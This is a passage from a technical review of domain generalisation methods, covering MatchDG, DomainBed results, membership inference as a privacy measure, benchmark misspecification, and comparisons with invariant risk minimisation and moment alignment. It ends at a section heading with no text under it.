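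Same-class pairs help so little because the images in a pair are either both shifted or both unshifted. A shortcut feature that records only whether the lungs are low therefore has the same value for both images and adds nothing to the penalty.

The pairs do reveal one difference, because the size of the shift varies by source: 45 for NIH, 35 for ChexPert and 15 for RSNA, presumably in pixels. A feature that measures lung height exactly would therefore differ within a pair of healthy images. If this difference drove the network away from the shortcut, MatchDG should help most when the two training sources have very different shifts. Its results run the other way:

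| Target | Shifts in the training sources | Difference | MatchDG minus ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | 45 and 35 | 10 | +3.1 points |
| NIH | 35 and 15 | 20 | −0.2 points |
| ChexPert | 45 and 15 | 30 | −1.9 points |

Three noisy results can't establish a trend, but they provide no evidence that the penalty removes the shortcut. The network can still use lung height and avoid the penalty by reducing it to a binary feature. With shifts of 45 and 15, any threshold between 0 and 15 separates the classes in both sources, so the distance within every matched pair is zero.

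Matching can even favour the shortcut, because two patients with pneumonia have different patches in their lungs. A wrong pair therefore penalises a detailed representation of the disease but not the yes-or-no shift feature. This may be why RandMatch scored 5.6 points below ERM on ChexPert. MatchDG's selected penalty weight was 50, the largest value in the search, so a weak penalty is not the explanation.

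By contrast, an image and its augmented copy can show the lungs at different heights. All the methods trained on cropped images, but only MDGHybrid penalised differences between an image and its copy. This agrees with the CoRe experiment on glasses, where adding copies of photographs made almost no difference without a penalty. On RSNA, MDGHybrid still closed only about half of the gap between ERM and a network trained on RSNA itself.

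### DomainBed with equal tuning

All the MatchDG results above come from its developers, who tuned their own method and copied many of the competing scores from other papers. DomainBed's first release did not include MatchDG, but it tested related penalties under equal conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave each of nine methods 20 random settings for each test domain and repeated the whole study three times, which took 45,900 trained networks. These are the average accuracies over seven datasets, in percent:

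| Method | What it matches | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | Overall means and covariances | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | Overall distribution | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | Overall distribution | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| CDANN | Distribution within each class | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. The largest lead in the table was MMD's 0.9 points with leave-one-domain-out validation. That lead came entirely from Colored MNIST, where MMD scored 42.6% and ERM 34.2%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. On the other six datasets combined, MMD was slightly worse than ERM.

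CDANN, the only class-conditional method in the comparison, did not perform well enough to justify its extra complexity. With training-domain validation, it scored 0.8 points higher than ERM on VLCS, a collection of four photograph datasets, but 2.9 points lower on PACS. The comparison omits C-MMD, C-CORAL and pair penalties, so it provides only indirect evidence about matching by class or object.

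ERM's strong results came partly from better ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM beat the best average they had found in the literature on all four datasets they checked. They credit a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more data, and add that the same techniques might also improve other methods.

DomainBed's small batches may put penalty methods at a disadvantage. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that the original IRM experiments used batches of 25,000 examples, while DomainBed uses fewer than 512, which makes differences between domains harder to estimate. But large image networks usually train on small batches, so this is also a practical limitation of the methods.

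*A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compares methods using DomainBed's default settings. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, it reports accuracies of 60.6% for ERM, 62.4% for CORAL, 59.9% for MMD and 59.3% for CDANN. CORAL also ranked first of these four, and CDANN last, in the original DomainBed results for this dataset. Simply matching means and covariances, as CORAL does, may therefore give a small, repeatable gain on some data.

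### Privacy attacks as a second measure

In their study of privacy, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether matching also makes it harder to tell which examples a network trained on. Their membership inference attack labels an example as training data if the network's loss on it is below a threshold. With medical data, a successful attack could reveal that someone was a patient.

On rotated digits and clothing, PerfMatch had the highest accuracy on unseen angles and the lowest attack accuracy in every setting. RandMatch had higher accuracy than IRM but also more leakage, so accuracy on new domains does not guarantee privacy.

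A more accurate network can be easier to attack. Suppose networks A and B both have a loss of 0.1 on every training example. On new examples, A has a loss of 0.1 in 80% of cases and makes confident errors in the rest. B classifies every new example correctly but less confidently, with a loss of 0.4. An attack that labels any example with a loss below 0.2 as training data is always right on B. With equal numbers of training and new examples, the same attack is right only 60% of the time on A, because most of A's new examples have the same loss as its training examples.

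The methods fall in the same order by attack accuracy as by mean rank, which measures how close true partners are in the representation. Mahajan and colleagues therefore propose using the attack to check whether a network has learned stable features when the true pairs are unknown. But the examples outside the training set came from unseen domains, so the attack also succeeds against a network that is merely less confident at new angles, even if it has not memorised its training examples.

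With differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single example, PerfMatch was consistently more accurate than ERM at the same formal level of privacy. On digits, PerfMatch resisted the attack about as well without noise as with a moderate amount, but only the added noise gives a provable privacy guarantee.

These results are strongest for methods that know the true pairs. On the X-rays with RSNA as the target, MDGHybrid leaked the least membership information and MatchDG came second, but the ranking followed the gap between training and test accuracy, so it added little beyond that gap. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) had earlier found attack accuracies near 50%, the level of random guessing, for models built on known causal features, and 65–80% for ordinary models. Baluta, Shen and colleagues modelled six variants of the attack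 in *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization* (2022) and concluded that generalisation and leakage share several causes that interact. A single attack score is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of stable features alone.

### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts

The privacy study also shows that relying on a shortcut can raise test accuracy. Mahajan and colleagues tested models on the slab data again, where noise replaces the spurious linear feature in some examples, at noise levels of 0.2 and 0.9. ERM was more accurate at 0.2 than a network given only the stable slabs, but at 0.9 only the methods that relied on the slabs did well.

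The reversal occurs because the linear feature becomes less accurate as noise increases. At a noise level of 0.2, a classifier using only the linear feature is right on the 80% of examples without noise and on half of the rest, or 90% in total. That equals the best possible accuracy from the slabs, whose labels are wrong 10% of the time. At 0.9, the linear feature gives only 10% + 45% = 55%. Testing on a new domain therefore reveals that a classifier relies on this shortcut only if the shortcut is inaccurate enough there.

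Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks fail this requirement. They compare many models' accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on a new domain. If the two rise together, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*, using every correlation in the training data tends to help in the new domain too. The benchmark therefore cannot show the benefit of removing a harmful correlation.

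In the version of Colored MNIST with a quarter of the labels wrong, relying more on colour raises accuracy in the training domains and lowers it in the test domain. Colour alone gives an average accuracy of 85% in the two training domains and 10% in the test domain, while shape alone gives at most 75% in any domain. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), many of the image datasets that the researchers checked in DomainBed and WILDS, another benchmark collection, instead show "accuracy on the line", meaning that models with higher accuracy in familiar domains also tend to have higher accuracy in unseen ones.

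Stanford HAI gives a medical example of the kind of test Salaudeen and colleagues want. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube would miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest finding such cases, rather than constructing them, by looking for natural events that change a correlation, such as a pandemic.

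A dataset can show accuracy on the line and still contain shortcuts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar domains do worse. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test set. Such a search will find some groups by chance, but the size of these groups and the similarity of their images make chance a less likely explanation.

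Averaging over test domains can hide the same problem. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods fail on Colored MNIST only in the domain where the link between colour and label reverses, and stay accurate in the other two. Adding another training domain with the usual link did not fix this, but adding one with a reversed link brought the worst result much closer to the typical one. The choice of training domains therefore mattered, not just their number.

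By this standard, MatchDG's best results provide little evidence about shortcuts. In Rotated MNIST, all ten digits appear at every angle, so the angle does not help to predict the label. The test measures whether a network can recognise digits at unfamiliar angles. PACS likewise changes the style of the pictures without building in a misleading link between style and class. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly note that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets in which the domain clearly changes how images relate to labels.

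The X-ray data tests whether a model relies on a shortcut, and MatchDG made clear progress there only with augmented pairs. On the slab data, PerfMatch beat ERM by 20 points, but only when it used the correct pairs. These two results are much stronger evidence for matching the right objects than for MatchDG's way of finding them.

### Large pretrained networks and the current position

Pretraining has since changed scores on these benchmarks far more than alignment penalties did. On DomainNet, a large collection that includes photographs, sketches and clip art, ERM with ResNet-50 scored 41.2% in DomainBed, and CORAL scored 0.6 points higher. HyperAI's copy of a leaderboard, *Domain Generalization On Domainnet*, lists scores of about 62% to 65% for methods built on CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions.

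These scores do not show that the newer training methods are better at domain generalisation, because the networks and their pretraining data also changed. The highest entry, PromptStyler, does not train on images from the source domains. CLIP's pretraining data may also include many sketches and cartoons, in which case the "unseen" domain is unseen only during the final stage of training. A fair test would compare the same pretrained network with and without the penalty, on a kind of image that is rare in the pretraining data.

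Large networks still have trouble with shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on training sets with different proportions of images containing misleading cues. As the proportion rose from 0% to 100%, accuracy improved on images with such cues but fell on ordinary ones. The models may have learned a new shortcut that works against the old one, so improvement on difficult examples does not by itself show that a model relies on stable features.

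On the standard image benchmarks, an alignment penalty alone still does not reliably beat well-tuned ERM. Vuong and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion and contrasted such penalties with SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many points in training and improves on ERM by a large margin. SWAD does not require the domains to have similar representations. Some newer papers claim benefits from alignment. For example, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from a method that aligns classes and accounts for label shift. Because the method also uses a training procedure that simulates new domains, its overall score does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

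Strict invariance can also make some loss unavoidable. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, derive a lower bound on the loss for representations whose joint distribution with the label is the same in every domain. Suppose that sharp images at one hospital fully determine a balanced yes-or-no diagnosis, providing 1 bit of information, while blurred images at another provide only 0.4 bits. An invariant Φ can then carry at most 0.4 bits about the diagnosis at either hospital. The average loss on the sharp images is therefore at least 0.6 bits, although a classifier using the full images could reach zero. The bound requires that one classifier can be optimal for the original images at both hospitals. Object matching causes the same loss if it pairs a sharp image with a blurred copy.

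Losing some accuracy on familiar data can be worthwhile when a shortcut reverses. In a test on text from November 2026, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared ERM with IRM on three datasets, each with three kinds of artificial shortcut. IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on familiar data, but 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate when the shortcut pointed the other way. These figures show that an invariance penalty can beat ERM by a wide margin when relying on the shortcut directly lowers test accuracy, but they don't show that MatchDG would do the same, because IRM is not a matching method.

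## Comparison with invariant risk minimisation

Matching penalties compare representations across domains, whereas invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares how the label depends on the representation. The two approaches agree on some datasets, including Colored MNIST, and conflict on others.

### One classifier head for every domain

Arjovsky and colleagues look for a Φ on which a single head h is optimal in every training domain:

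$$\min_{h,\Phi}\ \sum_{d=1}^{m}L_d\big(h(\Phi(x)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\in\arg\min_{h'}L_d\big(h'(\Phi(x)),y\big)\ \text{ for every } d$$

To check the constraint, one could freeze Φ and refit the head on each domain separately. If Φ includes the background of cow photographs, the refitted heads differ, because green grass is stronger evidence of a cow in one domain than in the other. With squared error or cross-entropy, the best head predicts the average label given Φ, so the constraint requires that average to be the same in every domain.

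Solving this problem exactly would require refitting every head after each change to Φ. The obvious shortcut of penalising the distance between h and each refitted head fails in the regression example where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Let c be the scale of X₂ within Φ. As c shrinks, the refitted heads' weights on X₂ grow to compensate. The penalty therefore increases as Φ approaches the right answer and drops to zero only when c is exactly zero.

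The practical version, IRMv1, needs no refitting. Φ outputs the prediction itself, and the head only multiplies it by w = 1. The penalty measures how quickly each domain's loss would change if w changed:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{d=1}^{m}\left[L_d\big(\Phi(x),y\big)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}L_d\big(w\,\Phi(x),y\big)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

For half the squared error, the derivative is E[Φ²] − E[ΦY], which is zero when rescaling the predictions would not reduce the loss in that domain. IRMv1 only tests whether the same fixed head is optimal in each domain and does not compare domains directly.

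### How the two conditions relate

Bayes' rule connects the IRM condition to class-conditional invariance. For a value φ of the representation in domain d,

$$P_d(y\mid\phi)=\frac{P_d(\phi\mid y)\,P_d(y)}{\sum_{y'}P_d(\phi\mid y')\,P_d(y')}$$

Under class-conditional invariance, P_d(φ | y) is the same in every domain. If there is also no label shift, meaning that the class frequencies P_d(y) are the same in every domain, then by Bayes' rule P_d(y | φ) is the same too, so the IRM condition holds.

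This implication fails under label shift, as in the earlier example of a feature with the same error rates at two hospitals. The probability of pneumonia given Φ = 1 was 0.80 at the hospital where half of the patients had pneumonia and 0.50 at the one where a fifth did. IRM would therefore penalise this feature, although its distribution within each class is the same at both hospitals.

The reverse implication fails even without label shift. Suppose an X-ray shows no patch, a faint patch or a dense patch, and these findings mean a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of pneumonia at both of two hospitals:

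| Finding | All patients, A | All patients, B | Pneumonia patients, A | Pneumonia patients, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 40% | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Faint patch | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Dense patch | 40% | 20% | 72% | 36% |

Half of the patients at each hospital have pneumonia, and the same head is right at both, so the finding meets the IRM condition. But dense patches are twice as common among pneumonia patients at A as at B, so a class-conditional penalty discourages the network from using the finding. In MatchDG's causal graph, the stable features always meet the IRM condition but meet the class-conditional one only under extra assumptions.

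Arjovsky and colleagues show that this problem is common. They consider inputs with finitely many possible values, a fixed rule for the label with some random errors, and domains that differ only in how common each input is. The raw input then meets the IRM condition, but for almost every pair of input distributions, only a constant representation matches exactly within classes. The result depends on the random errors, because without them a Φ that copies the label would match perfectly.

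A representation Φ that equals the label on every training example also meets the IRM condition, whichever features it uses. IRM therefore does not prevent a model from relying on the shortcut in the two-dimensional counterexample or on the X-rays with shifted lungs, where the shortcut predicts the training labels perfectly.

### Colored MNIST under both conditions

The original Colored MNIST task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Shape and colour agree with the recorded label this often:

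| Feature | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Because the two classes are about equally common, each figure is both the share of a class that has the matching feature, as in the class-conditional test, and the probability of the label given that feature, as in the IRM test. Shape passes both tests and colour fails both. Using colour and shape together also fails. If both point to a positive label, the probability of that label is 0.96 in the first training domain and 0.92 in the second. If only shape does, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.43 respectively.

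With unlimited data and exact constraints, the two conditions would therefore lead to the same classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that matching within classes could in principle solve the task equally well. In practice, the strength of each penalty matters. To compare them, code the label and both features as −1 or 1 and use half the squared error. The best predictor from shape alone is then 0.5 times the shape, and the best from colour alone is 0.7 times the colour:

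| Quantity, summed over the training domains or classes | Shape only | Colour only |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| IRMv1 penalty | 0 | 0.0098 |
| Squared distance between the domains' class means | 0 | 0.0392 |

Colour lowers the classification loss by 0.24 and adds little to either penalty. If training can also rescale the colour prediction, using shape alone gives a lower total loss only when λ is above about 25 for IRMv1 or 12 for the class means. A search range for λ that suits one penalty may therefore be far too low for another. The calculation leaves out predictors that combine colour and shape, which a real network can also learn.

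In the original experiment, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test domain. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network given only grey images. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRMv1's settings were chosen using test accuracy, while ERM's were arbitrary. In the later CACM experiments, IRM scored 50.0% on the colour task, about 20 points higher than C-MMD but no better than guessing.

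*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) gives a more direct comparison. Its method, MRI, requires the average prediction within each class to be the same in every domain, which is a weaker form of class-conditional invariance. The practical version, MRI-v1, matches only the average product of prediction and label. With balanced labels of −1 and 1, this average is half the gap between the two classes' average predictions.

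They trained IRMv1 and MRI-v1 in two ways. The first adds a squared penalty, as usual. The second, the augmented Lagrangian method, also adds a term that builds up for as long as the constraint remains violated, so it does not need a huge λ. These are the results on Colored MNIST, where the oracle is ERM trained on data in which colour does not predict the label:

| Method | Training | Test accuracy | Test loss |
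|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Ordinary | 10% | 1.44 |
| IRMv1 | Squared penalty | 23% | 0.69 |
| IRMv1 | Augmented Lagrangian | 66% | 0.69 |
| MRI-v1 | Squared penalty | 63% | 0.66 |
| MRI-v1 | Augmented Lagrangian | 65% | 0.64 |
| Oracle | Ordinary | 74% | 0.58 |

Changing the optimisation method raised IRMv1's accuracy by 43 points, while the best results for the two conditions differ by only one point. A network that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Huh and Baidya found that the squared penalty often drove IRMv1 to this useless solution.

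Methods with similar accuracy can also differ in test loss. On a version with fewer label errors, IRMv1 and MRI-v1 reached 91% and 90% accuracy with the augmented Lagrangian, but their test losses were 0.47 and 0.29. A classifier that relies somewhat on colour can still give the right answers if shape has more influence, but its confidence is wrong when the link between colour and label reverses, which raises the loss without lowering accuracy.

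MRI needs the class frequencies and the distribution of the stable features to be the same in every domain, so it would fail on the two hospitals with different shares of dense patches. Neither MRI-v1 nor IRMv1 significantly outperformed ERM on VLCS or on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different locations.

### When IRMv1 accepts colour

The failures of IRMv1 are not all due to poor optimisation. Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, shape and colour, and solve the problem exactly. In one version, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees 80% of the time in the first training domain and 75% in the second. The table gives the predictions for a shape that indicates a label of 1, and the loss in a test domain where colour agrees only 10% of the time:

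| Method | Colour agrees with shape | Colour disagrees | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 as λ grows without limit | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM ignores colour, but IRMv1 relies on it even more than ERM does, because IRMv1's head is a single number that can only scale all the predictions together. In the first training domain, the average label is 0.95 when colour agrees with shape and 0.38 when it disagrees. IRMv1 predicts 0.96 and 0.29, so the first prediction is too high and the second is too low, but the two errors cancel in the derivative. They also cancel in the second domain, so the penalty is zero in both. A more flexible head could correct the two predictions separately, so exact IRM rules out this solution.

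Increasing λ makes the problem worse, because the solution moves steadily from ERM's predictions to those in the last row. Adding training domains does not help if colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each one. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these proportions, IRMv1 and ERM had similar test losses. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

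Even exact IRM can select the wrong feature. In another of their examples, X₁ and X₂ each meet the IRM condition, but a predictor that uses both is not invariant. The loss from X₁ is 0.47 in every domain, while the loss from X₂ is 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies by domain. If θ is negative in all the training domains, IRM selects X₂, which does worse than X₁ wherever θ is positive.

Kamath and colleagues note that requiring the joint distribution of Φ and Y to be the same in every domain would lead to X₁ instead. Class-conditional invariance meets this requirement when class frequencies are the same across domains, as they are here. This is an advantage of the stronger condition, but it disappears under label shift.

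Sampling error is another difficulty. When colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in three training domains, the limiting form of IRMv1 finds the right predictor. Changing these proportions by half a percentage point or less, as sampling might, can make it predict zero for every input, because no useful predictor then satisfies the constraint exactly. A moderate λ tolerates such errors, so λ should grow only as the amount of data does.

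### The penalties at zero training error

Large networks often fit every training example, and this affects the IRM and matching penalties differently. Mahajan and colleagues tracked both penalties during ordinary ERM training on Rotated MNIST and Rotated Fashion-MNIST. The IRM penalty approached zero along with the training error, even though the network was not trained to minimise it, while the matching penalty stayed well above zero.

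The formulas explain this result. Suppose the network classifies every example correctly with the same margin m, the score in favour of the right label. With the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is −m/(1 + e^m). Its square is 0.057 at m = 2, 0.0011 at m = 5 and about 0.0000002 at m = 10. A network can therefore make the penalty negligible by becoming more confident, whichever features it uses. The matching penalty depends on distances between representations, which can remain large even when every prediction is correct.

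Mahajan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ERM also minimised the IRM penalty on Colored MNIST. This case is more worrying because colour is a real shortcut in that dataset. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a network that fits every example has memorised the errors, and its performance on the training data no longer shows that colour is less reliable in one domain than in the other.

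The vanishing penalty is less informative about IRM on the rotated images. The image determines the digit at every angle, so even the unprocessed image, used as the representation, meets the IRM condition. IRM therefore doesn't require two rotations of a digit to have similar representations, which is consistent with its accuracy being close to ERM's.

A penalty that stays positive can still influence training, but that influence may not be useful. Random same-class pairs, for example, give a positive penalty even between identical domains. The experiment shows that the matching penalty does not become redundant when training error vanishes, but not that it removes spurious features.

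### How many domains IRM needs

With only a few training domains, a combination of spurious features can look stable by chance. The guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear representations requires more than n − r + n/r sufficiently different domains, where n is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of Φ. With 100 input dimensions and a rank of 10, it requires more than 100 domains. They suggested that two domains are often enough in practice, as on Colored MNIST.

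Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact threshold in a simple model. Given the label, the stable and spurious features are normally distributed. The stable features have the same means and variance in every domain. In domain d, the spurious features have mean μ_d for one class and −μ_d for the other, and they all have variance σ_d². The input is a linear mixture of all the features.

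Let d_s be the number of spurious features. With more than d_s training domains, IRM finds the best classifier that uses only stable features, except in degenerate cases. With d_s or fewer domains, if the domains' spurious-feature means are linearly independent, a classifier that also uses spurious features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower training loss, so IRM selects it instead.

Two domains with two spurious features are enough to show why:

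| Domain | Means for positives | Variance of each feature | Mean of 3z₁ + z₂ | Variance of 3z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Training 2 | 3 and 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The best weight on a normally distributed feature of this kind is twice its mean divided by its variance. For 3z₁ + z₂, this weight is 1 in both domains, so IRM accepts the combination. In a new domain where both means change sign, it tends to predict the wrong class. A third training domain would normally rule out such a combination, because two adjustable weights cannot satisfy three unrelated requirements.

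Class-conditional matching would reject 3z₁ + z₂ with only two domains, because its mean and variance both differ between them. But this depends on the variances changing. If z₁ and z₂ each had variance 1 in both domains, z₁ + 2z₂ would have mean 5 and variance 5 in both, and would pass both the IRM and class-conditional tests.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a classifier using only spurious features can satisfy IRM and have a lower error rate in the training domains than the best stable classifier. The result requires that there are no more than d_s training domains and that the spurious features predict the label well enough. Images may contain thousands of spurious features, while most datasets have only a handful of domains.

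Their result for nonlinear networks is more pessimistic. They construct a Φ that uses only the stable features near the training data but uses all features elsewhere. With 100 spurious features, one version of this Φ differs from the ideal on at most about four training inputs in a million, so its IRM penalty is tiny. In a domain far enough from the training data, it behaves almost exactly like ERM, and its error rate can exceed 97% if the spurious features reverse strongly enough there.

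The same construction would defeat a matching penalty, because Φ contains only stable features on nearly all the training inputs. However, the theorem shows only that such a Φ exists, not that training would find it, and a smooth or simple network may be unable to switch features so sharply.

The number of domains needed also depends on how strictly the method enforces the condition. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two different domains are enough for exact IRM to identify every invariant predictor when there are finitely many possible inputs and the domains vary smoothly in a precise sense. The corresponding result for the linear heads used in IRMv1 requires infinitely many domains.

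### Iterative feature matching

Chen and colleagues reduce the number of domains by comparing covariances. Their model extends that of Rosenfeld's group. The label Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

$$Z_1\mid Y\sim N(Y\mu_1,\Sigma_1),\qquad Z_2\mid Y\sim N(Y\mu_{2,d},\Sigma_{2,d}),\qquad X=S\,(Z_1,Z_2)$$

Z₁ contains r stable features, Z₂ contains d_s spurious ones, and the matrix S mixes them into the input. The covariance of the spurious features in each domain is

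$$\Sigma_{2,d}=\bar\Sigma_{2,d}+G_dG_d^{\top}$$

The first part is arbitrary within a size limit, and an adversary could choose it. The entries of G_d are independent random draws, so an exact match between domains is unlikely. The test domains reverse the means of the spurious features.

Their algorithm, iterative feature matching (IFM), described earlier, uses a new group of domains in each round and keeps the largest matching set of directions. It checks for matches by comparing the average products of the features within each class, which depend on both their means and their covariances. It stops when r directions remain, then trains an ordinary classifier on them using all the domains.

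Choosing the largest set keeps the stable features, because they always match. To see why the spurious ones disappear, suppose a set of k spurious directions survives a round. Describing this set takes about k × d_s numbers, and each additional domain imposes about k² equations on them. After roughly d_s/k domains, there are more equations than unknowns, so an exact match is very unlikely. A small group of domains can therefore halve the number of surviving spurious directions.

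Each new group has fresh randomness, so it halves the number of spurious directions again, and 1,024 directions shrink to one after ten rounds. Chen and colleagues make this argument rigorous by covering the space of possible directions with a fine grid, bounding the probability of a match at each point, and adding up these probabilities.

The theorem gives the number of rounds as O(log d_s), and Chen and colleagues describe the number of domains the same way. Their description leaves out some logarithmic factors in the size of each group of domains. As stated, the supporting lemma allows each group to grow with log d_s too, which would make the total number of domains closer to (log d_s)², still far fewer than d_s when there are thousands of spurious features.

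The same paper proves that ERM and IRM can fail in this model with as many as d_s domains. For ERM, it describes cases where any linear classifier whose training accuracy exceeds a certain threshold is wrong at least half the time in every test domain. The threshold can be only slightly above 50% when spurious features greatly outnumber stable ones.

For IRM, the proof requires a combination of spurious features whose best weight is 1 in every domain. Each domain restricts the possible combinations to the surface of an ellipsoid that passes through zero. A result from topology implies that these surfaces generally meet an even number of times. Since they meet at zero, they must also meet at another point, which is a spurious predictor that IRM accepts. IRM will select it over the stable features if it predicts the training labels better.

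The first experiment used data from almost the same model, with three stable features, 32 spurious features and 1,000 examples per domain, and between three and 15 domains. IFM had the highest test accuracy for a given number of domains. C-CORAL, which matches means and covariances within classes while training the classifier, also needed far fewer domains than ERM or IRM.

The second experiment added a row of 28 noise pixels to MNIST digits in 12 domains. In training, the mean of the noise was fixed for each digit, but its covariance changed between domains. In the test domains, the noise was unrelated to the digit. IFM was unsuitable because its matching stage does not use the classification loss and would not find features that identify digits. Chen and colleagues instead applied C-CORAL to several layers of a network, which worked better than matching only the last layer. Using a separate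 group of domains for each layer worked almost as well as using all domains for every layer. But the layers had to become narrower, and three layers of 24 units gave no significant improvement.

These results support covariance matching when spurious features can be detected from their covariance, because both datasets were designed that way. The theorem relies on random variation in the covariances, so it gives no guarantee when only the means change between domains. Chen and colleagues mention a simpler but fragile algorithm that needs only a constant number of domains in their model, which suggests that the random covariances make the problem much easier.

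The guarantee also assumes unlimited data in each domain, a known number of stable features and a linear mixture. Most importantly, the stable features must have the same distribution within each class across domains. If two hospitals had different shares of dense patches within a class, IFM could discard the patch feature, while IRM would keep it.

### Matching gradients and Hessians

*Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) places IRM and feature matching in a common framework. It keeps Φ fixed and studies how each domain's loss changes with the classifier head's weights θ. The gradient ∇L_d gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian H_d, a matrix of second derivatives, gives its curvature. If the losses have similar slopes and curvatures near a good θ, a head that works well in one domain should also work well in another.

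Their theorem bounds how much worse a head can do in a new domain. If one head is optimal in every training domain, all the gradients are zero there, and the main term that remains is the largest difference between two domains' Hessians. Otherwise, the bound also includes the size of the gradients and the differences in how far the shared head is from each domain's optimum. Several methods then reduce different parts of the same bound:

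- IRMv1 makes the gradient small in every domain.
- Gradient matching makes the gradients similar across domains.
- Hessian matching makes the curvatures similar.

The link to feature matching comes from the formulas for a linear head with cross-entropy loss. For two classes, with labels 0 and 1 and predicted probability p,

$$\nabla L_d=\mathbb{E}_d\big[(p-y)\,\Phi\big],\qquad H_d=\mathbb{E}_d\big[p(1-p)\,\Phi\Phi^{\top}\big]$$

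The gradient is a weighted average of the features, and the Hessian is a weighted average of their pairwise products. If the classes are balanced and an untrained head always predicts 0.5, matching gradients means matching the difference between the class means. Matching Hessians then means matching the average pairwise products over both classes, which is close to what ordinary CORAL does.

This correspondence weakens as training succeeds. When the network is confident and correct, p − y and p(1 − p) are both close to zero, so the gradients and Hessians match even if the features still differ. Penalties on the features do not vanish in this way. Mahajan's group observed the same difference between MatchDG and IRM.

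The theorem also assumes that the new domain is a mixture of the training domains. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable because mixtures of many normal distributions can approximate any smooth distribution, but that argument does not apply when there are only a few training domains. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, so no mixture of the two gives a domain where it agrees 10% of the time. If the new domain is a mixture, its loss cannot exceed the largest training loss, so making every training loss small would be enough to make the new domain's loss small.

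Their algorithm, closed-form moment alignment (CMA), penalises differences in both gradients and Hessians:

$$\frac1m\sum_{d=1}^{m}\Big(L_d+\alpha\,\|\nabla L_d-\overline{\nabla L}\|^2+\beta\,\|H_d-\overline H\|_F^2\Big)$$

The bars denote averages over the domains. CMA calculates the derivatives from formulas like those above, which is much faster than estimating full Hessians by sampling. They tested it by fine-tuning a small vision transformer on five DomainBed datasets, alongside Fishr, an earlier method that approximately matches Hessians:

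| Method | Colored MNIST | PACS | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.5% | 80.2% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 55.7% | 80.2% | 68.7% |
| Fishr | 62.0% | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| CMA | 62.5% | 81.6% | 71.5% |

About two-thirds of CMA's average gain over ERM comes from Colored MNIST, and its lead over Fishr is only 0.3 points. All these scores use oracle selection, which tunes each method on the test domain. Chen and colleagues do not claim to outperform existing methods, and present the results as support for their framework.

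## Later methods that align same-class examples

MatchDG fails when both images in a pair share the shortcut, as in the chest X-rays with shifted lungs. Later methods also align examples by class, but they change which examples they compare or what they hold fixed when comparing them.

### Contrastive losses with different pairs

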